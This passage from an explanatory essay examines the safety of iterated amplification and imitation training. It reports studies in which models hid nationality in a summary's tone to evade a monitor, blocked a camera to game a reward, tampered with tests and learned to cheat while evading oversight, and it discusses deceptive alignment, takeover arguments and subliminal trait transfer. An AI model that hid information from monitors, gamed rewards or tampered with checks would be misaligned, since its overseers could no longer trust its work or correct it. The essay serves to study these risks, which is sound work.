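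The MONA student scored about 0.4. The student with ordinary training scored higher, even though its summaries almost never triggered the monitor, because it had learned to hide nationality in their tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote that her debt-to-income ratio was "very low". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that her expenses left "very little disposable income". Switching nationalities greatly reduced this student's score and made no difference to the MONA student's.

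An accident in the experiment suggests that the monitor did not teach the student to hide information. In one run, the researchers reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, so it rewarded the student for mentioning nationality. The student still hid nationality in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the original model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this influenced what it tried during training.

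In the third environment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. It earned a reward of 1 for each box and lost 0.01 for each move, and the task ended when a camera detected a box going in. By pushing one box in front of the camera, the agent could get both boxes into the hole and earn nearly twice as much. Agents that optimised over a long enough series of steps learned to block the camera, while MONA agents pushed in a single box. In another test, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training it with MONA removed this behaviour.

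The forecasts in the grid came from a program that already had the intended solution, so the test is weak evidence about whether people could have supplied them. Adding random errors to the forecasts made MONA agents less reliable. Agents could still do well without blocking the camera if they optimised over a somewhat longer horizon, but choosing that horizon required knowing how many steps the exploit took.

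Another environment gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating, including hiding their price limits in their opening bids, but never settled on one. Under both training methods, the agents ended up bidding up to their limits, so there was no exploit for MONA to prevent.

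### Forecasts that depend on outcomes

MONA loses much of its protection if the overseer bases its approval on results. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. The student wrote a summary, a frozen model used it to make the loan decision, and the student's approval depended on whether that decision matched the record. The student again learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, because the frozen model responded to the tone.

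An amplified overseer could have a similar problem without seeing any results. Farquhar and colleagues describe an overseer that asks a prediction market how well an action will turn out. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without saying why. The overseer would then approve the summary. In amplification, copies of the model replace the traders. If the person asks them how well a step will score, they may accurately forecast a score that includes the gain from the exploit. The person would need to ask whether the step helps in the way people intend, and check the reasons.

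The safest forecast in their analysis is based on how the overseer would finish the task alone. An overseer using this forecast approves a step only if it could make use of that step itself, which also restricts the student most. They expect that a compromise will work better in many cases, with the overseer judging a step's usefulness by assuming that the student will continue from there.

Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 to show people the simulated outcome of an AI system's advice before they rate it, so that they don't reward it for telling users what they want to hear. This may well help with a single piece of bad advice. But Farquhar and colleagues think ratings based on forecasts will be safer for very capable systems, because ratings based on outcomes can bring back exploits that take several steps.

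### What step-by-step approval costs

A student trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained on outcomes. This can be an advantage when the reward is wrong, as it was with the programming tests, but it is a loss when the reward is right. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have had great difficulty finding that move, because the overseer would not have seen its value beforehand. They don't recommend the method for current systems, where developers can still mostly find and fix reward exploits.

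A recent experiment gives an idea of why developers like outcome rewards. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, trained small models on household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), questions that need web searches (Search-QA) and purchases on a simulated shopping site (WebShop). Ordinary outcome training with GRPO gives every action in a successful attempt the same credit. The researchers' method, TASPO, gives more of that credit to actions that look better to a copy of the model that has seen advice from other successful attempts. They also report results for self-distillation, which trains on that copy's token-by-token preferences without the outcome reward. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the success rates were:

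| Training | ALFWorld | Search-QA | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 31.7% | 0.8% |
| Self-distillation only | 28.1% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Outcome reward only (GRPO) | 74.2% | 36.4% | 63.3% |
| TASPO | 86.3% | 43.4% | 78.1% |

These figures show that a per-step signal computed without the outcome can be nearly useless, even in tasks with clear goals. They don't measure how much performance is lost by using MONA, because the copy's preferences show how advice changes what it would write and don't predict how useful an action will be.

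TASPO uses its step-by-step signal in nearly the opposite way to MONA. It gives positive credit to every action in an attempt that did better than average, and uses the signal only to shift some of that credit between actions. If the attempt succeeded by blocking a camera, training would still reinforce the action that blocked it. This matters less for Yang and colleagues' tasks, which have reliable checks of success, than it would for a transit plan.

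### Exploits that take one step

MONA doesn't prevent a student from exploiting the reward in a single step. In the programming test, the student could still have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, because this takes no preparation. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately. They expect exploits within one step to be easier to find, but describe this as a practical argument, not a guarantee. MONA also doesn't completely rule out exploits that span several steps, since a student may come across one by accident or have learned it before training began.

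MONA leaves a serious gap for iterated amplification. When the student answers a question and the team scores the whole answer, there is only one step, so reward-based distillation already works like MONA. The one-in-a-million bad answer still comes to dominate the student's output, because its score is too high. MONA helps when the student has to act repeatedly, for example by searching the web, writing files or helping to produce the evidence that the team will later use to judge it.

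A developer could combine the two kinds of limit by having the team forecast the value of each step and keeping the student near an imitation of the team. Over a long task, however, the increases in likelihood allowed at each step multiply. With q = 0.5 at each of ten steps, a harmful series of actions could become up to 1,024 times as likely as under imitation. The real increase should usually be much smaller, because a step that only prepares a later exploit gets no extra reward unless the team mistakes it for useful work.

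## Does removing the reward remove the risk of misaligned behaviour?

A student trained only to copy its teacher has no score to exploit, so it can't drift towards answers that merely impress a judge. But matching the teacher's answers doesn't show why the student gives them, or whether the teacher is aligned. In iterated amplification, the teacher is a team made up mostly of models, and a student that copies the team accurately will also copy any misaligned behaviour.

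### A student with its own goal

Evan Hubinger prefers imitation to approval training because imitation's ideal limit consists entirely of people. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, he treats this as an answer only to the question of outer alignment, which is whether people would like a model that truly pursued its training objective. Inner alignment is whether training produces such a model. A student model might have a quite different goal and match its teacher only because a mismatch would lead training to change it. It could then stop matching once in use. Hubinger calls this deceptive alignment. He doesn't consider a model safe to amplify just because it behaves like its teacher.

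Even a student that sincerely tried to match its teacher could cause trouble, since more computing power would help it predict better. Hubinger hopes to avoid this with a "myopic" student, which chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, and ignores the answer's consequences. A student that cared about consequences might give simpler, less useful answers to make the person reading them easier to predict. He thinks checking for myopia might be easier than looking for deception directly.

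The team inspects each student with help from earlier ones, so the team is at least as capable as anything the student has learned to copy. That may not be enough, because a student that compresses the team's work into one fast model could become more capable than the team, and hiding a bad aim may be easier than finding one. Hubinger also describes a version that trains the student directly to lower the team's estimate of how likely the student is to do something catastrophic. That estimate is a score, so the student could again learn to fool the team.

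Comparing answers is a slow way to catch such a student. In a 2018 post on MIRI's website, the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky considered a predictor that copies people well but swaps in a harmful message one time in a million. Each comparison with a real person multiplies this predictor's odds, relative to an honest one, by 0.999999. Lowering the odds by a factor of 1,000 therefore takes about seven million comparisons, or about 19,000 years of work if each takes one person a day. Christiano replied that, under plausible assumptions, a fixed number of comparisons per bad predictor might be enough, but he hadn't worked out how. He put more hope in examining the model itself.

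### Cohen and Hutter's defence of imitators

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced model trained to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. Their main argument is that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A model that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person and easy to tell apart from one. Advanced training should produce a good imitation, so anyone who expects a catastrophe has to explain carefully how training would fail so badly.

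Cohen and Hutter then answer six attempts at such an explanation, two of them from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky first argues that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about, and that the part of the model making those decisions might seize the world's resources to predict more accurately. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only ever affected the computation around it. The simplest account of its experience leaves out any influence on the outside world, so it has no reason to try to exert such influence. Yudkowsky also argues that a model that can simulate human planning must contain a planner, which could pursue its own plans. They answer that producing a plan is different from carrying it out. Even if the planner works out which emails would get a computer built, nothing in the imitator sends them.

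The researcher David Krueger suggested that "do X as well as possible" may describe the training data more simply than "do X as a person would". Cohen and Hutter reply that even people's most careful work looks nothing like a plan that secures X by first taking over the world. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that treats its own output as a story about a superintelligent AI and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author can describe a takeover but can't write a plan for one that would succeed, and neither can a good imitation of that author.

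Christiano's argument is the strangest. A predictor might take seriously the idea that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data, and will slip in well-timed errors to gain influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter think a predictor would prefer a simpler hypothesis that leaves the beings out. (Christiano claims only that his argument may be correct, and Branwen only that his story is plausible enough to discuss.)

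The remaining argument is about deceptive alignment and comes from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others. Cohen and Hutter point out that the paper's examples involve agents trained by reinforcement learning, so the examples don't show that an imitator would also be deceptive.

To deceive its trainers, an agent hidden inside the network must believe that it runs on a machine on Earth, that its outputs affect how training changes it, and that its outputs will later affect the world. Imitation training does not require these beliefs. For all the agent has observed, its world could end as soon as the network finishes its calculation.

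The other concerns the network's parameters. A deceptive student must still contain some part that predicts what the person would do. During training, the hidden agent can only approve that part's answer, since changing it would make the student less accurate. A constant "yes" could therefore replace the agent. Every training step also adjusts the parameters that hold the agent's goals, and an agent with only one usable choice can't control those adjustments. Training should therefore gradually remove the agent and reuse its parameters to make the student more accurate. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that can name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If training continues with pictures alone, the network gradually loses the ability to name artists.

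They concede that this is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on the network's design and gets more complicated if the same parameters serve several purposes. The point about beliefs also has a weakness. A language model's training data includes a great deal about how developers train and use language models, so the model may not have to learn this from the effects of its own outputs. Cohen and Hutter hold that connecting such knowledge to its own outputs would make the agent's picture of the world more complex, but the added complexity could be small for a model that already has the rest of the knowledge.

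All these arguments concern models that imitate people, but a student in iterated amplification does that only in the first round. After that, it imitates a person working with many models. The main argument relies on a historical record, and none exists for such teams, which designers build to do what people can't. The reply to Branwen is also weaker here, because a capable enough team might be able to write a takeover plan that works.

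The point about parameters still applies, because it doesn't depend on whom the student copies. The point about beliefs applies less clearly. Copies of the student join the next team, whose answers become the next training data, so a student's answers influence later training, though the student may never learn this. Overall, Cohen and Hutter give good reasons to worry less about a student in the early rounds, but much weaker reasons to trust the team that a student copies in later rounds.

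### Can safe parts make an unsafe team?

In his MIRI post, Yudkowsky grants that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person, but he doubts that the same is true of a large team. As he understood Christiano's plan, each member would work for a day and pass messages to others, and nobody would see the whole picture.

He compares this to philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules that produce sensible Chinese replies. Yudkowsky thinks the whole system can understand Chinese even though the person doesn't. But the person can't use the room to order food they like, because they don't know what the messages mean. In the same way, good people who operate the parts of a computer can't make its program good if none of them understands the program.

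Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimisation, a calculus-based method for training neural networks. Suppose each member of the group starts the day knowing only arithmetic and could learn algebra by the evening. He couldn't see how they would ever invent the method, except by blindly running a program smarter than any of them. Their good intentions would then have no effect on the program's aims.

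Christiano agreed that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole, but he thought misalignment is "the result of specific optimization pressures in the system". He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He thought the real disagreement was about whether people can break hard thinking into small pieces, and proposed to settle it with experiments. Ought tested something close to this with teams of people, but the results didn't settle the question.

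Harmful optimisation can enter a team through ordinary steps. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines a member who asks what the user wants, receives a rough description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions sound sensible, but together they start a search for whatever scores highest on that description. The description then acts as a flawed reward, even though the people who set it up meant well.

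Christiano accepts that good sense won't prevent this. Team members have to know which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, which he considers an important unsolved problem. He also mentions that ideas and habits may compete as they spread through the team, and the winners could be harmful. His reply to Yudkowsky therefore explains what the team has to avoid, but doesn't yet give its members a way to recognise it.

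### Security amplification

Even a careful team has to choose between options, and in the earlier example, choosing between two answers was enough to spread a rare flaw. Christiano's intended remedy is security amplification.

Christiano first sets aside failures that happen by chance. If a team member goes wrong at random one day in a million, the others can outvote that member, and the team might fail only one day in a billion. He calls this reliability amplification. An "attack" is a message that makes an agent misbehave consistently, and voting doesn't help against it. If a clever argument persuades one copy of a person to sabotage the work, it will persuade all ten copies who hear it. Security amplification is meant to make the team harder to attack than any of its members.

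The method splits the input so that no member sees all of it. Christiano gives the example of a phrase that makes any reader fail. If different members handle different words and pass on only what they need to, perhaps nobody reads the whole phrase. A misleading argument is harder to deal with, because somebody has to judge whether each step follows.

Christiano sketches why splitting should help. Imagine a way of choosing questions at random, and let μ(Q) be the probability that it produces the question Q. He defines the question's complexity as

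k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

so rarer questions are more complex. Half the time, the random process picks a question and then takes one of the N subquestions it leads to. If Q′ is a subquestion of several questions Qᵢ, then

μ(Q′) ≥ Σ μ(Qᵢ)/2N

For instance, many questions about history involve asking when something happened. Suppose 64 equally common questions each split into 16 subquestions, one of which they all share. That shared subquestion is at least twice (64/32) as common as any of the 64 questions, and therefore simpler. If splitting always makes questions simpler, and the simplest attack on a person is more complex than the smallest pieces the team needs, then the team can reduce any input to pieces that are safe to read.

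Christiano doubts that his definition of complexity is the right one, but he thinks people could test whether simple questions are safe. One person who writes a question every 30 seconds can produce about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people can produce two million. He expects people who deliberately look for attacks to find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random questions would, so the ten could check the equivalent of roughly 100 million random questions. He would feel fairly safe relying on an attack taking more than 100 million random questions to find, but fairly unsafe relying on a figure like 10³⁰.

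The team also loses some skills when the input is split. Wei Dai's example is translation, which people often do well without being able to explain how. A team in which nobody sees the whole sentence will translate it badly, and after enough rounds may only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepts the loss and hopes the team can make up for it by learning to use outside information, including human experts. He later wrote that splitting the input can't provide security by itself. Even if security amplification works, it removes only the flaws that come from people, not those that the training process adds.

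Dai raised a related worry that people can make mistakes when breaking a task down, since this is a bit like programming. He still thought the overseer could search more safely than reinforcement learning, because it can adapt each search to the situation.

In a simple model, whether flawed answers become more or less common can depend on how many answers the team chooses from. Suppose the team always picks the best-looking of n answers, flawed answers always look best, and security amplification divides the share of flawed answers by s in each round. While flaws are rare, their share changes by a factor of about n/s per round. If s = 4 and the team chooses from two answers, a flaw that affects one answer in a million affects one in two million after the next round. If the team chooses from ten, the flaw becomes 2.5 times as common each round and affects about 1% of answers after ten rounds.

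This supports Dai, because an overseer can keep n small where it suspects a flaw, whereas a reinforcement learning run may reward the best of many thousands of samples. It also supports Christiano, because a competitive system will often need a large n, and flaws then stay rare only if s is also large. Nobody knows what s would be for a real team, or whether it would stay above 1.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

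The team's answers can also carry faults that no reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarises the basic experiment. Researchers give a teacher model some trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. The teacher then continues lists of numbers, and a student trains on the results. When asked, the student often names cats as its favourite animal, although its training data contained only numbers.

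The training here is pure imitation, so it involves no reward. Cloud and colleagues found the effect with misaligned behaviour as well as animal preferences. Their data included code and written reasoning as well as number sequences.

Other researchers have since confirmed the effect with models that anyone can download. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) had each teacher produce 30,000 number sequences, filtered them, and trained students on 10,000. They compared each student with one trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. One of the new traits was admiration for Donald Trump. The Qwen student whose teacher had this trait named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the comparison student.

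A simple classifier could barely distinguish numbers written by a teacher model that loves pandas from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where guessing would score 0.5. This suggests that an overseer would struggle to find such traits by reading the data. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, likewise conclude that a standard check of the data would miss them. They think it is more promising to examine how the data would change the student's parameters.

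The effect is far from universal. van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favoured. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the unrelated models Qwen and OLMo. When the OLMo teacher favoured cats, for example, the Qwen student named cats in 1.2% of its answers, compared with 2.0% before training. Other work has found some transfer between different models when the questions cover a wide range of subjects.

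The most serious challenge comes from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). To save compute, LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a number called its rank. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standard instructions at the start of each prompt. Before training, Qwen named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After learning from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed them.

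In iterated amplification, the team contains copies of the previous student, and the next student may well start from the same model, which is one of the conditions that favour transfer. If the developers train all the next student's weights, Nief and colleagues' result suggests that traits like these would not pass through unrelated data. But they tested harmless preferences in small models, so their result doesn't rule out transfer of other traits. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports a change to the training process that suppresses the effect without harming task performance.

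Good traits can spread in the same way. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used one model to write the training answers and another as the teacher. The student's behaviour followed the teacher much more than the model that wrote the answers. An aligned teacher could correct a misaligned student even with data similar to the data that had misaligned it. This is encouraging for amplification if the team is trustworthy, but it also means harmless-looking answers don't make a misaligned teacher safe to learn from.

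### Copying demonstrations of reward hacking

A student model can learn to exploit scores without receiving one. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues built a set of demonstrations called School of Reward Hacks. According to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), it has 1,073 tasks of 35 types, including 100 programming tasks. In one task, the user asks for a haiku and says it will be scored on syllables and the number of nature words. The demonstrated answer mostly repeats "tree", "river" and "leaf". After training on such harmless tricks, models also behaved badly in unrelated situations.

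A larger experiment, *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, used 8,993 invented tasks in which the prompt explains how the model will earn its reward. In one, a drone inspects a burnt warehouse for the fire brigade and earns a point for every hot spot it photographs. It could earn more by starting fires with a welding torch and deleting the torch from its log. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to copy successful cheating on tasks where the cheating did only minor harm. Its success rate at cheating on tasks where this required serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. When they trained it only on tasks without oversight, its success rate at cheating that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%.

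The tasks were all artificial and similar in structure, and they told the model far more about its reward than a real task would. Some untrained models cheated successfully on over half the tasks that required both serious harm and evading oversight, while others did so on fewer than 10%, perhaps partly because they recognised a test. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* adds some evidence that cheating generalises, since two models trained on exploits could find at least one kind they hadn't found before.

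A student that imitates a mostly honest teacher may still learn to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, models could either solve a maths puzzle or tamper with the test that checked their answer. When just 1% of the examples copied from a teacher showed tampering, the student learned to tamper, and the behaviour returned and grew stronger in later reinforcement learning. A developer who distils an amplified team by imitation and then adds a round of reward training could run into the same problem.

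Filtering out bad answers does not necessarily remove the risk. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment that removed every answer that cheated and reinforced only the honest ones. The student still became more likely to cheat, apparently because the reasoning written before the honest answers discussed cheating more than usual. The 2018 version of amplification avoids training on such reasoning because its students see only questions and final answers, but this would not stop a trait that passes through the answers themselves.

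### Small losses over many rounds

No student will copy its teacher exactly. Yudkowsky argues that exact imitation is harder than outperforming the teacher. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, a system that could imitate people exactly would have to be more capable than they are, and so would be dangerous before anyone could use it as a safe building block. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't plausible. He wants imperfect students to be "a lot dumber" without becoming harmful, which depends on an overseer that can see what the student is doing and on methods for preventing rare disasters. If someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

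The kind of error matters as well as its size. Yudkowsky would trust a copy of Christiano that differed only in being five IQ points less intelligent, but not a copy that people merely couldn't tell from the original, since it could have any flaw that people can't detect. He would also want evidence that goodness survives a second stage, in which an imperfect student copies a team of imperfect copies.

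A student may make mistakes that build up within a single task, but the errors here build up from one student to the next. Suppose each student departs from its teacher's standards in 0.1% of its answers. If the team relies on one reply from the previous student, and the person never notices a bad reply, the share of bad answers after n rounds is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If the team needs two good replies, as it did for the permutation task, the share is

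1 − 0.999^(2ⁿ − 1)

because each round doubles the number of earlier answers that have to be right. The team could also put each question to three copies and take the majority reply. If the copies make their mistakes independently, two of them will rarely be wrong together.

| Rounds | One reply needed | Two replies needed | Two replies, each a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
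| 5 | 0.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 64% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2.0% | almost 100% | 0.1% |

The person applies the same standards in every round and may catch some of the bad replies, so the real figures could be lower. More replies per question would raise them. Voting looks very worthwhile, since it keeps the error at 0.1% with three times as many calls to the student.

However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If a student has inherited a bad habit from its teacher, all three copies have it. When their mistakes are identical, voting can't correct them, and the share of bad answers still reaches 64% by the tenth round.
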